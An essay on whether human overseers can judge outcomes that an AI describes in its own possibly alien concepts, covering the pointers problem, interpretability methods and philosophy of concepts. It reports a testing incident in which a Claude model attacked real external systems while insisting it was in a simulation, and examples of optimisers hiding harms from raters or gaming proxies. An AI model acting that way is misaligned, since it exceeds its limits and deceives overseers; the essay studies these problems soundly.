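# Whether human overseers can evaluate AI outcomes described in the AI's own internal concepts

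## Rating outcomes through a machine's description of them

Many proposals for keeping advanced AI systems under human control rely on overseers, people whose judgements of outcomes direct or correct what a system does. Chatbot developers already work this way when they train a model on people's choices between two answers. Judging an outcome is harder when it is a future state of the world that only the AI can predict in any detail, because the overseer then depends on the AI to describe it. The description can be plain if the AI makes its predictions in concepts that people also have. But if some of its concepts have no human counterpart, someone has to translate the prediction into terms a person can judge, and how much of its meaning would be lost is an open question.

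### World models, ontologies and utility functions

Suppose a household robot has to give a visiting friend lunch. Its camera produces a grid of pixel values many times a second, and a kitchen scale gives a weight in grams. The robot has to infer from these readings that there is a cheese sandwich on the table, because that would explain both. It can then predict other things, such as what the camera would show from the other side of the table, or how two hours of sun would affect the cheese.

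An AI's world model is the part of it that represents the state of the world and predicts how it will change. The presence of the sandwich, its freshness and the friend's appetite are latent variables in that model, which means the model infers them from observations and never observes them directly. A mind's ontology is the whole set of concepts or latent variables it uses to describe the world. Two minds can describe the same kitchen in different ontologies. A person thinks that the cheese has been out too long, while the robot might track a quantity with no name in any language that blends bacterial growth, humidity and the time since the fridge door last opened. An outcome description states, in some ontology, what the world would be like after an action.

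A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. It might give 10 to a friend eating and enjoying a sandwich, and −50 to the friend getting food poisoning. De Blanc observed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that an agent's utility function may refer to the states or entities of the agent's own ontology. A rule about sandwiches therefore can't rate an outcome from a description that doesn't refer to sandwiches. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues use the term only for objectives over elements of the agent's world model, which they distinguish from reward that the agent receives as another sensory input.

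### Fitting a utility function to people's ratings

If human values have many parts and losing one can ruin an outcome, then hand-writing a rule for rating outcomes is difficult if not impossible. Soares (2015) drew that conclusion in *The Value Learning Problem* and turned to learning from labelled examples, which is how programmers get a machine to recognise cats. Human-in-the-loop specification means building or correcting a utility function from people's ratings or comparisons of outcomes. The AI describes the outcomes it predicts, a person rates or compares them, and a learning algorithm fits a utility function to her answers. The AI can then use that function to score outcomes she never saw.

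Soares raised a difficulty with the first step by asking what format a data set of outcomes would take. A cat recogniser classifies images, but a value learner has to classify outcomes. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) offers one answer. A generative model synthesises sequences of hypothetical behaviour, a user gives every transition a numerical rating, and supervised learning fits a reward model to the ratings.

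Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask for comparisons instead of numbers. The task is to drive a simulated car round a track while staying off the grass and, in a harder version, avoiding potholes and other cars. An encoder compresses each camera image into a much shorter latent vector $z$. A recurrent network, which carries a memory state $h$ from one moment to the next, predicts the next $z$ from the current one and the driver's action $a$. A decoder turns $z$ back into a picture. A person drives for a few minutes inside this learned simulator, occasionally going off the road on purpose so that the record includes bad outcomes.

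The program then draws pairs of segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, from those drives, decodes them into video clips, and asks the person which she prefers and whether safety was the reason. The last step fits a function $\hat r$ that scores each moment. It turns total scores into a probability that she prefers the first clip:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(h^0_t,z^0_t,a^0_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(h^0_t,z^0_t,a^0_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(h^1_t,z^1_t,a^1_t)}$$

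Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities match her answers as closely as possible. The target probabilities also depend on her reasons. With one choice of weights, the target is 1 for a preference based on safety and 0.75 for an ordinary preference, which pushes $\hat r$ to separate safe from unsafe driving more widely. To act, the car simulates many sequences of actions, adds up $\hat r$ along each, and carries out the beginning of the sequence with the highest total. Kazantzidis and colleagues call $\hat r$ a reward model, but because it takes latent states as input, its sum over a drive is a utility function in Taylor and colleagues' sense.

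The person watches clips, however, while $\hat r$ operates on latent states. The decoder turns only $z$ into a picture, but $\hat r$ also takes in $h$, which nobody sees. This probably does little harm in a racing game, because grass, potholes and collisions all show up in a clip, but the same structure applies more generally. When the AI's internal description of an outcome is $z$, an overseer sees $D(z)$, and her rating depends on $z$ only through $D(z)$. If two outcomes $z_1$ and $z_2$ differ but $D(z_1)=D(z_2)$, she has to rate them alike. If the fitted function scores them differently, the difference comes from how the algorithm happens to generalise, not from her judgement. The untranslated remainder is the part of $z$ that is lost when it is put into human terms.

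Even in this toy system, a scoring rule is hard to carry from one ontology to another. The game gives +10 for each new patch of track and −1 for grass or kerb. Kazantzidis and colleagues could not use this score in place of human raters because it does not correspond to the states of the learned simulator, so they had to recruit people.

### Why rating sensor readings is not enough

Having people rate the raw record, meaning the footage and the scale readings, instead of the AI's description faces two objections. The first is that records can mislead. Taylor and colleagues point out that a printed photograph of a sandwich and a rock of the right weight produce the same readings as a real sandwich. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, raised a more basic objection in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which is that most of what people value is not in the record, even when nobody has tampered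 with it.

The host of the lunch wants his friend to be happy, but he can only infer happiness from a smile, and his friend could be smiling while hating every minute. If the host learned this, the smile would not comfort him. Wentworth models such a person as a textbook decision-maker with a causal model over variables $X$, who acts to maximise the expected value of a utility $u(X)$. Nearly all the variables in $X$ are latent. They include trees and other people's feelings, but mostly not photon counts at the retina. The utility depends on the actual values of those variables, not the person's estimates of them. A rating the person gives after looking at pictures can at best report $E[u(X)\mid \text{pictures}]$, and an AI that optimises the rating will look for whatever raises that estimate.

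In an example from Wentworth, an AI shows someone snapshots from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in a country that few cameras reach. The snapshots happen not to include it, so she ranks that world level with an otherwise similar one without a genocide. In other worlds, mass graves appear on the news, and she ranks those worlds low. An AI trained on her rankings would therefore learn to keep mass killing out of the news.

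More pictures would help only up to a point, because people care about more than they will ever observe, including strangers they will never meet or hear of. Someone who pays to have her name engraved on a plaque aboard a departing spacecraft wants the name to be there, even though she might never find out if an engineer left it off. Having people rank the AI's actions instead of its pictures doesn't help much either, because they cannot foresee everything an action will do and their world models may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into those models at all. Wentworth asks what a premodern thinker would have made of genetic engineering.

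He therefore frames the problem as finding which functions of which variables, in the world or in another mind's world model, match the latent variables in a person's model. Some latent variables match nothing, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that plans with that person's world model will inherit its mistakes, but if it plans with a better model, her values may no longer be defined. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up post, notes that readers have since applied the name "pointers problem" to several related problems.

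One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a highly capable AI will know very well what people mean by their words, so the words already pick out the right variables. Wentworth replied that even if matching variables exist somewhere inside the AI, people need to know which ones they are, or have some other way to point at them, before they can train the system on them. Another commenter noted that "understands what I mean" covers two abilities. An AI might link each thing in a person's world model to the same thing in its own, or it might just be very good at predicting how the person will react to words. It is not obvious that an AI with the second ability would also have the first.

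Wentworth asks what in the AI's model matches human concepts. An overseer who rates outcomes also needs a translation in the other direction, because the AI's predictions are first expressed in its own variables and must be translated into the overseer's.

### What counts as a concept

Whether an AI has concepts that people lack depends on what a concept is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities (such as telling cats from other things and drawing conclusions about them), or abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. Christopher Peacocke, who defends the abstract view, argues that there may be concepts that humans can never acquire because of their intellectual limitations, and that anyone who equates concepts with mental representations will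 struggle to account for them. His opponents answer that a type of representation can exist even if no mind ever contains an instance of it. Both camps can therefore allow for concepts that humans cannot acquire.

Three narrower definitions of a concept are more useful in practice, and they suit different kinds of evidence. The first, from neuroscience, identifies a concept with a neural representation that combines information from several senses. In Antonio Damasio's account, areas high in the brain's hierarchy respond to combinations of simpler features and can reactivate those features. The concept of a dog is a pattern that links how dogs look and sound, and perhaps the motor routine for throwing one a ball.

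The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors describes concepts as regions in a space of quality dimensions. His standard example is colour, which has three dimensions: hue, which runs round a circle; chromaticness, which runs from grey to full intensity; and brightness, which runs from black to white. Colours that are almost black or almost white can vary very little in chromaticness, so the space is shaped like a spindle, and blue is one region of it. These dimensions describe human experience rather than physics. Wavelengths of light lie along a line, but hues form a circle because of how the visual system works.

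The third definition comes from research on artificial neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. A concept is a direction in that space, or a more complicated pattern, that tracks some feature of the input. To look for a dog direction, a researcher can average the activations over inputs that contain dogs, subtract the average over inputs that don't, and check whether new inputs with dogs lie further along the resulting vector than inputs without them. The feature need not have a name, and a direction can track it reliably and help the network predict even if no one who inspects the direction can say what it tracks.

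### The argument that people cannot rate such outcomes

An alien concept is one an AI uses that has no adequate counterpart among current human concepts. The case against human-in-the-loop specification for very capable systems has four premises.

1. A person can rate an outcome only under a description she understands.
2. Capable AIs describe outcomes partly in alien concepts.
3. People can neither translate those concepts into their own nor learn them well enough to rate with them.
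4. What the human version of the description leaves out matters to how good the outcome is.

So people cannot specify a utility function over such outcomes.

Premise 1 has a parallel in work on oversight of present-day systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system. On its account, the capacity to intervene depends on having enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to take it. An overseer who rates predicted outcomes is trying to intervene before anything has happened, and has only the description to judge by.

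The second premise comes in degrees. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, a philosophical paper, considers an AI that has identified some factor as crucial. The factor might be a known disease or parasite. It might be an undetected disease, in which case people lack a word for it but know what kind of thing they are missing. Or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle even to tell what sort of thing to look for.

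*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an online essay, contains an extreme version of premise 3. In a scenario the essay labels oversimplified, AI systems have fundamentally alien ontologies, and no faithful and robust translation of human concepts into them exists. The argument needs only that translation and teaching fall short for the concepts premise 4 is about.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4, because the first three premises establish only that the overseer rates an incomplete description, and people often judge things well enough from incomplete descriptions. Soares gives the standard reason to worry about omissions. He takes up an early proposal by Bill Hibbard, since withdrawn, to build a machine that seeks out signs of positive human emotion, and imagines outcomes laid out along three axes: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how large they are on average,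 and how much they matter morally. In nearly all of human history, the happy-looking objects have been people about two metres tall. A goal that includes only the count would lead instead to enormous numbers of tiny animatronic dolls, because an optimiser will push variables missing from its goal, such as size and moral worth, to extremes whenever that raises the count. Anyone can see what is missing from Hibbard's goal, because moral worth is a human concept. If the missing axis were a concept humans lack, the overseer's ratings would contain no information about it either, and she would have no word for what had gone wrong.

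## What makes a concept alien to people

Premise 2 is that capable AIs describe outcomes partly in alien concepts. These range from ideas nobody has had yet to ideas nobody could ever have. The premise is easy to accept for concepts close to the first, but the evidence for it is much weaker for concepts close to the second, which would damage human oversight the most.

### Four grades of alienness

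An *undiscovered* concept is one that people lack but would grasp if someone explained it. Transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets, were undiscovered until Georg Cantor's work, and students now learn about them in lectures. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, remarks that these numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them. The household robot's nameless quantity for the state of the cheese is also merely undiscovered, because a short phrase can explain it.

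An *unwieldy* concept is one that people could write down in full but that is too complex for anyone to hold in mind. Suppose the robot's quantity depended on forty thousand measurements, with a separate correction for every pair. A person could check any single term and still not know whether a high value meant a good outcome.

An *extra-dimensional* concept depends on a quality dimension, in Gärdenfors's sense, that people do not represent. An electronic nose, for example, is an array of gas sensors, and a neural network can learn to sort air samples by how all the sensors respond over time. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that such devices divide up the physical world differently from human senses. A network trained on their output may therefore group samples in ways that match no smell people perceive. People would still know roughly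 what the network was tracking, namely chemicals in the air.

An *untranslatable* concept has no adequate human counterpart, and no amount of explanation would give people one. Nobody has found a confirmed example. Pierucci and colleagues imagine one they call a latent attractor. Activating it makes a network's processing of apparently unrelated inputs converge on one region of its activation space, and no known property of the inputs explains which ones end up there.

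These differences matter because the case against human-in-the-loop specification depends on concepts that also satisfy premise 3, which means people can neither translate nor learn them. AI systems already produce ideas that people had not had. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture linked to Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem, but outside mathematicians then checked and analysed the argument, so people could understand whatever was new in it. Unwieldy concepts could satisfy both premises if they have no good summary. Untranslatable concepts, if any exist, satisfy both by definition.

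### Ability, goals and opacity

People also call AI alien because it has superhuman abilities or strange goals, but neither makes its concepts alien. A calculator multiplies faster than any person, but it does the same multiplication that people do. The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that values only the number of paperclips in the world, has a goal that people can understand even though nobody shares it.

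A third is ordinary opacity, when people can state a question about a system's internal workings but can't answer it. Pierucci and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which Anthropic's testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up let the models reach other organisations' real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence to the contrary. Making the truth clearer did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic later warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. It is hard to establish whether the model thought its targets were real, but people understand every concept in that question, and Pierucci and colleagues do not offer the case as evidence of an alien concept.

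A concept also isn't alien to people just because their language has no word for it. Russian speakers use separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). English speakers call both blue, but they can still see the difference.

### Locating a representation without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues call a model's untranslatable concepts xeno-representations. They write $M$ for the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and $H$ for the part of $M$ that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are whatever is left:

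$$X = M\setminus H$$

$H$ leaves out any human concepts that the model lacks. Its boundary also depends on what "adequately" means, which the paper leaves open, and on whose concepts count, since a chemist might understand a feature that other people don't.

The more useful part of the proposal is a distinction between locating a representation and interpreting it. To locate one, researchers look for a pattern of activations that recurs across many inputs, then change the pattern and see what happens. If $Z$ is the pattern and $Y$ is something measurable about the output, they test whether

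$$P(Y\mid do(Z=z+\delta))\neq P(Y\mid do(Z=z)),$$

where $do$ means that the researchers set the value themselves. They also need to push the activations equally hard in random directions, because any large enough disturbance will change the output somehow. If the effect is specific and repeatable, they know where the representation is and what it does to the output.

People may not know what a pattern represents even when its effects are stable. In one of the paper's invented examples, amplifying a pattern makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter *a*. This effect is arbitrary but easy to state, so the pattern belongs in $H$. A candidate for $X$ would have equally stable effects, but every attempt to label it would give weak or inconsistent results.

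This last condition is a weak point because meeting it shows only that people have not found a label so far. At the time of the experiment, researchers could not tell an untranslatable concept from one that people had yet to discover.

Locating a pattern could still help with control, since engineers could monitor or suppress it without knowing what it meant. It would help an overseer less in rating outcomes, because she could learn that one predicted future contains more of the pattern than another and still have no reason to prefer either future.

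### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a model's internal states allow more distinctions than people could ever describe. Suppose a network's internal state at some point is a list of activations $z=(z_1,\ldots,z_m)$, and let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of all possible states. Any yes-or-no property of the state, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the subset of $\mathcal Z$ where the answer is yes. The possible properties are therefore all the subsets of $\mathcal Z$, which together are called its power set, $\mathcal P(\mathcal Z)$.

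A description, whether in English, algebra or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. A single numbered list can contain all finite strings, ordered for instance by length and then alphabetically. So descriptions can pick out at most countably many properties.

If $\mathcal Z$ is infinite, no such list can include every property. Given any list of properties $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ and an infinite sequence of distinct states $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, we can define a new property that holds of $z_n$ exactly when $P_n$ does not. This property differs from each $P_n$ at $z_n$, so it is not on the list. This is Cantor's theorem, and it implies that some properties of the network's state have no finite description.

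The mathematics is correct, but it has little bearing on actual networks. Nearly all the subsets counted are arbitrary scatterings of points. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and require that a representation stably track some regularity and play a part in the network's computation. That requirement removes the infinite surplus of properties with no finite description, because any property a trained network computes has one. The network is a finite list of weights plus the code that runs them, and these, together with a note of where to look, describe the property.

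Real networks also store numbers with finite precision, so $\mathcal Z$ is finite. If it has $N$ states, there are $2^N$ properties, and a long enough list of states could specify any of them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and rely on a gap in complexity instead of a gap in cardinality. A layer with only 100 activations of 16 bits each has up to $2^{1600}$ states. Because there are fewer than $2^k$ descriptions shorter than $k$ bits, most properties of that layer need a description about $2^{1600}$ bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

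But a trained network's properties are not typical in this respect either. A model with ten billion 16-bit weights fits in a 20-gigabyte file that determines everything the model computes, but an overseer cannot use that file. She needs a description short enough to read and clear enough to judge by. Counting subsets cannot show whether such a description exists, so the argument does not support untranslatable concepts in particular. It does draw attention to unwieldy ones, since a network can compute things whose only known exact description is the network itself.

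The paper's examples are hypothetical, so they don't fill the gap. In one, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Expectation violation" would be a rough human label for a more precise relation. In another, researchers steer a model gradually from its representation of love towards its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. These representations are lists of numbers, so there is always a midpoint between them, but as Pierucci and colleagues say, it is interesting only if the model uses it systematically. Nobody has yet reported an experiment showing that a model does.

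### Whether researchers find only what they look for

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, keeps finding familiar concepts such as sentiment, location, truth and refusal. This is odd if models contain alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare it to the puzzle, attributed to Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has seen aliens in so large a universe. They answer that researchers have mostly used tools that could only detect familiar concepts.

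A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to recover some property. She has to label the examples first, so she must already have the concept. Network Dissection, a method for image networks, compares each unit with a fixed vocabulary of objects, textures and colours. Sparse autoencoders need no labels to break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. But researchers commonly judge the results by whether people can label each feature sensibly, which counts against concepts people find strange.

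This is a good reason not to treat the published findings as a complete count. It weakens the evidence against alien concepts but is not evidence for them. To estimate how common they are, researchers would have to take features found without labels, keep those that affect the model's output, and count how many still resist interpretation after a serious effort. Even some of those may not be alien, because a feature can also be hard to label if it mixes several familiar concepts or is an artefact of the method. Readable labels can mislead too. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Menon and colleagues in which autoencoder features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.

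There are indirect reasons both for and against expecting AI concepts to match human ones. Language models learn mainly from human writing, and Pierucci and colleagues expect this to produce a large overlap with human concepts. They also cite contrary evidence from experiments on AI agents that learn to communicate while cooperating on a task. Kottur and colleagues found that such agents could achieve near-perfect results with signals that people struggled to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela started with agents that communicated in human language, and found that the language drifted away from ordinary usage when training rewarded only success at the task. These results concern messages, not internal concepts, but they show that a code can be useful to machines without being readable by people. Finding that separately trained networks converged on the same representations would not settle the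 question either, since the networks might all share a distinction that people lack.

The online essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers which kinds of concept are most likely to differ from human ones, and gives three reasons they might. There may be many ways to divide the world into concepts, and human needs and brains favour only some of them. Concepts that people don't use may be more useful for a given task. And the world's true structure may be very unlike the human picture of it, so better models would resemble that picture less.

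According to the essay, concepts of everyday things should nevertheless stay recognisable. There may be no better way to pick out dogs reliably than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are less stable. Physics has replaced many of its basic ideas since ancient Greece, while the idea of a dog has hardly changed. The essay also predicts that AIs will invent concepts for special purposes, as people did with the pawn in chess.

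None of these arguments is backed by data, and the essay's main example is milder than its title. It imagines a modern physicist trying to explain electronics in the year 500. His listeners would be lost, though they could have understood him with the right education. If the essay is right, an AI's descriptions of outcomes would probably still include people, dogs and sandwiches, and the unfamiliar concepts would appear in its descriptions of causes and effects.

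### A test for a missing concept

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell that a set of concepts is incomplete before anyone knows what is missing. In its example, someone who believes the Earth is flat navigates by her distances to the North Pole and the South Pole, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. When she dives into the ocean, both shrink together. She is missing the concept of depth, and the sign is that two concepts she trusts no longer relate to each other as she expects.

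To detect this in a neural network, they train three models on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model has to predict a few human-labelled concepts and then answer the question from those alone. A sparse autoencoder finds unlabelled features. An ordinary classifier answers the question with no restrictions, which shows which directions in activation space affect the answer. The program then measures how similar the concepts and features are, giving more weight to the directions that matter for the answer. Two known concepts $r$ and $l$ and an unlabelled feature $j$ are "frustrated" if

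$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl})\neq\operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}S_{lj}),$$

where $Z_{rl}$ is the similarity between the two known concepts and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ are their similarities to the feature. For the navigator, the two distances oppose each other, so $Z_{rl}$ is negative. Depth opposes both of them, so the product on the right is positive. The frustration score for a pair of concepts is the largest value of $|S_{rj}S_{lj}|$ among the features that frustrate it. Frustration isn't a logical contradiction, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another. It is a hint that something else is at work.

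In 50 simulations of each geometry, the average score was 0.198 on a round Earth and 0.126 on a flat one, a statistically significant difference ($p<0.01$). A version that ignored which directions mattered for the answer did not distinguish between the two.

Parisini and colleagues then generated 600 artificial datasets with 50 concepts each and gave the bottleneck model between 10 and 40 of them. It was right 71.8% of the time when the hidden concepts reinforced the correlations among the known ones, and 69.9% of the time when the hidden concepts opposed those correlations. The unrestricted classifier scored about 94% in both cases. Frustration therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between the two models.

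They also derive a formula for how well anyone could do without the hidden concepts. It assumes that the concepts follow a joint normal distribution and that the right answer depends on whether a weighted sum of them, plus some noise, is above zero. The best possible judge who sees only the known concepts is then right with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1+2T_2+T_3}{T_4+\sigma^2}}.$$

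$T_1$ measures the signal in the known concepts. $T_2$ is positive if the hidden concepts act in the same direction as the known ones and negative if they act in the opposite direction. $T_3$ is the part of the hidden signal that the judge can recover through correlations with what she sees, $T_4$ is the rest of the hidden signal, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise.

The simplest case has one known concept and one hidden one, with equal variance, equal weight and no noise. If the two are uncorrelated, the judge is right 75% of the time. A correlation of 0.8 raises this to 90%, and a correlation of −0.8 lowers it to 60%. An overseer can therefore judge quite well without understanding a concept if it correlates positively with concepts she does understand. But an optimiser may break the correlation, as with the happy-looking dolls in Soares's example.

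The tests on real data are less convincing. One used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. The bottleneck model first used positive and negative sentiment as its concepts, then added sentiment intensity. The other test used 887 photographs of gulls and terns. Its first two concepts were white upperparts and gull-like shape, and the third was solid wing pattern. Adding the third concept cut the average frustration between the first two from 0.045 to 0.005 for headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 for birds. Both comparisons gave $p=0.0488$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and were based on ten rounds of training that reused most of the same data. Accuracy rose by about 8 and 12 percentage points, but neither rise was statistically significant.

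The "missing" concepts in these two tests were concepts people already had, which the researchers withheld. The experiments suggest that a frustration score can flag a gap in a set of concepts, but they don't show that any network uses a concept people lack. When the score flags a gap, it identifies a direction in activation space but not what that direction means.

### Whether a whole ontology could be untranslatable

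The extreme version of premise 3 is that an AI's entire ontology is alien. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued that nobody can make sense of a completely alien conceptual scheme. He equated a conceptual scheme with a language, or a set of languages that translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language from which nobody could translate any significant range of sentences into ours.

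Something must distinguish an alien language from noise. One suggestion is that it organises the world, but organising requires separate things to organise. Someone can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be baffled if told to organise only the closet itself. If the aliens sort the same things that people do, the two languages already have much in common. Another suggestion is that the language fits the evidence. For Davidson, fitting all possible evidence just means being true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

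He then argues that people have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test, which requires a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each sentence, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*". Here *p* is a translation of *s* into the language of the theory, so without translations there is nothing to put in place of *p*.

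An intermediary doesn't help. Suppose people can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian says he can translate Plutonian, a language people can't translate. People would then have to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnian. The same doubt would arise if one AI vouched for its translation of another AI's concepts.

If Davidson is right, his argument rules out a totally alien ontology, or at least the possibility of recognising one. It doesn't rule out undiscovered or unwieldy concepts, which people can state in their own language, or a few extra-dimensional or untranslatable concepts in a mind that is otherwise easy to understand. Davidson allows that one language may have simple predicates that no predicate in another language matches. He says such failures of translation make sense when translation generally succeeds, as it would for a model with a large $H$ and a small $X$.

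Davidson holds that no general principle can force a choice between a difference in beliefs and a difference in concepts. If a man with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he may have made a mistake, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when a feature responds to most dogs and a few mops, because it could be a poor detector of dogs or a perfect detector of something else.

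Davidson, however, takes his evidence from the sentences that speakers hold true. Researchers can also observe and change a network's activations, so they could find a stable and influential pattern that they couldn't translate. A follower of Davidson might refuse to call it a concept, but the overseer's problem would remain if the pattern affected which outcomes the AI predicted or chose.

Nagel, by contrast, concludes that some facts cannot be expressed in any human language, and that people can have good reason to believe in such facts without being able to state them. His example is bats, which find their way by sonar. Sonar works unlike any human sense, and he thinks people can form only a schematic idea of what using it is like. He allows that this is a matter of degree, since some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of a tapping cane and might imagine a bat's experience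 a little better than others can.

But Nagel's claim is about experience, which he contrasts with knowledge of the physical world. A Martian scientist without sight could never experience a flash of lightning as humans do, but he could understand lightning itself. Similarly, people know that bat sonar gives the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects, even if they can't imagine how it feels. So extra-dimensional concepts are less of an obstacle than they first appear, because an overseer usually needs to know what a machine's variable tracks in the world. The exception is an outcome that includes minds very unlike hers. How good it is may depend on what life is like for them, and she could not learn that from a description of how those minds work.

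## What happens to values when new concepts appear

An AI could start out with much the same concepts as people and still end up with alien ones, by adding dimensions that human concepts lack. It might then be unable to judge an outcome described in the new concepts by its old values, or might reach conflicting judgments. In 2015, Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for a way to give an AI human-like concepts, and then asked what would happen to its values when it outgrew those concepts.

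### Giving an AI human-like concepts

People might tell an AI to stay inside "this lead box here", but that phrase is hard to define rigorously. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore considered telling the AI which of its behaviours were good or bad and letting it work out the concept itself. They worried that it would generalise differently from a person. Children who are praised for sharing learn to share partly because humans have an inborn tendency to return favours, and an AI without that tendency might learn something else from the same praise.

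Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, suggested that the gap might be smaller than this. For a given task and kind of data there may be one best way to organise the data, and very different learners may all arrive at it. His main evidence was word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, or vector. A system that learns to tell valid sentences from invalid ones has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne", so it needs to represent gender. Roughly the same difference vector turns out to separate many male words from their female counterparts:

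$$v(\text{king})-v(\text{man})+v(\text{woman})\approx v(\text{queen})$$

Nobody programmed this relationship in. Other researchers trained an image classifier on eight classes of image to place pictures near the matching words. When they gave it pictures from classes outside its training, such as cats, it put them in roughly the right region.

One objection is that these systems just absorbed human concepts from the human sentences they learned from. Sotala thought this was fair, but hoped that human feedback would also teach an AI human concepts. People's answers about what counts as leaving the box reflect how they categorize things, and an AI could learn those categories too.

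Sotala argued for the same strategy from neuroscience in his workshop paper. According to the abstract that MIRI published, the human brain seems to generate its concepts with a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms, so an AI that used similar ones might learn similar concepts. This would help with fuzzy concepts such as well-being and rights, which nobody can define formally. In the comments on *My new paper: Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, Sotala distinguished between defining a concept, which means listing its necessary and sufficient conditions, and specifying it, which can be done by building a system that can learn it. One reader compared specifying a concept to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it.

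The abstract lists four obstacles: human thought depends on having a body, it retains vestiges of evolution, concepts are partly social, and someone has to compare the AI's representations with people's. For the last of these, Sotala drew on brain-scan research. Shinkareva and colleagues (2011) recorded people's brain activity while they looked at the names of tools and dwellings and, separately, at line drawings of them. For 8 of the 12 participants, a classifier trained on the other participants' responses to the words could reliably tell whether the participant was looking at a drawing of a tool or a dwelling. Because the study used only two categories, this is evidence of a coarse similarity between people's concepts.

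Sotala proposed looking for the same kind of similarity between a person's brain activity and an AI's activations. Developers could also train the AI so that a classifier built from brain data could find human concepts inside it. That would help keep familiar concepts recognisable, but it wouldn't stop the AI from forming others. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, describes a $20,000 project to apply deep learning to "moral concepts", the concepts people use to define moral values.

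Jacob Cannell, commenting on Sotala's posts, made the stronger claim that any fixed dataset, objective and set of constraints has a single optimal solution, apart from equivalent encodings, and that good learners converge on it. This isn't true in general, because a problem can have several equally good solutions that really differ. Sotala replied that the argument also assumes that the same organisation is best for both brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. People combine sight and touch almost optimally, but he doubted that the brain represents abstract mathematics so well. Cannell pointed to vision, where the brain and artificial networks learn similar filters for edges and stripes in their first stage.

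Even if Cannell is right, his argument covers only learners with the same data and constraints. A new sensor would change an AI's data, and far more computing power would change its constraints. The reasoning that predicts human-like concepts at first therefore also predicts that a more powerful AI will stop using them.

Cannell's own safety proposal runs into this difficulty. He wanted to attach a language module that would turn the AI's internal states into sentences that people could read in a log. Sotala pointed out that people would have to keep retraining the module as the AI's world model changed. They would have no reliable examples to train it on, because they wouldn't know what the new concepts corresponded to. Cannell suggested training the whole system together so that its language would adapt along with its concepts. This might keep the sentences useful for whatever task the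 training rewarded, but people would still have no independent way to check what the sentences meant.

### Conceptual expansion

Gärdenfors suggests that most of the effort in learning new concepts goes into learning new quality dimensions, and that dividing up the new space is comparatively easy. Conceptual expansion means adding such a dimension, which can leave old rules undefined. Sotala illustrated conceptual expansion with four cases.

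Until about age five, children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. Learning the difference rarely causes trouble, because few of a child's values depend on it. She may have to change her mind about which glass of juice is better, but she can find out by drinking both.

The second case is landownership. For most purposes, people could once describe a piece of land by its boundaries on a map. When aircraft arrived, someone had to decide whether owners could forbid flights over their land. Sotala described the outcome as a limit on the height of ownership. He guessed at three reasons for it: a plane that flies high enough does the owner no harm, flying would be impractical if pilots needed every owner's permission, and before radar nobody could have enforced a ban.

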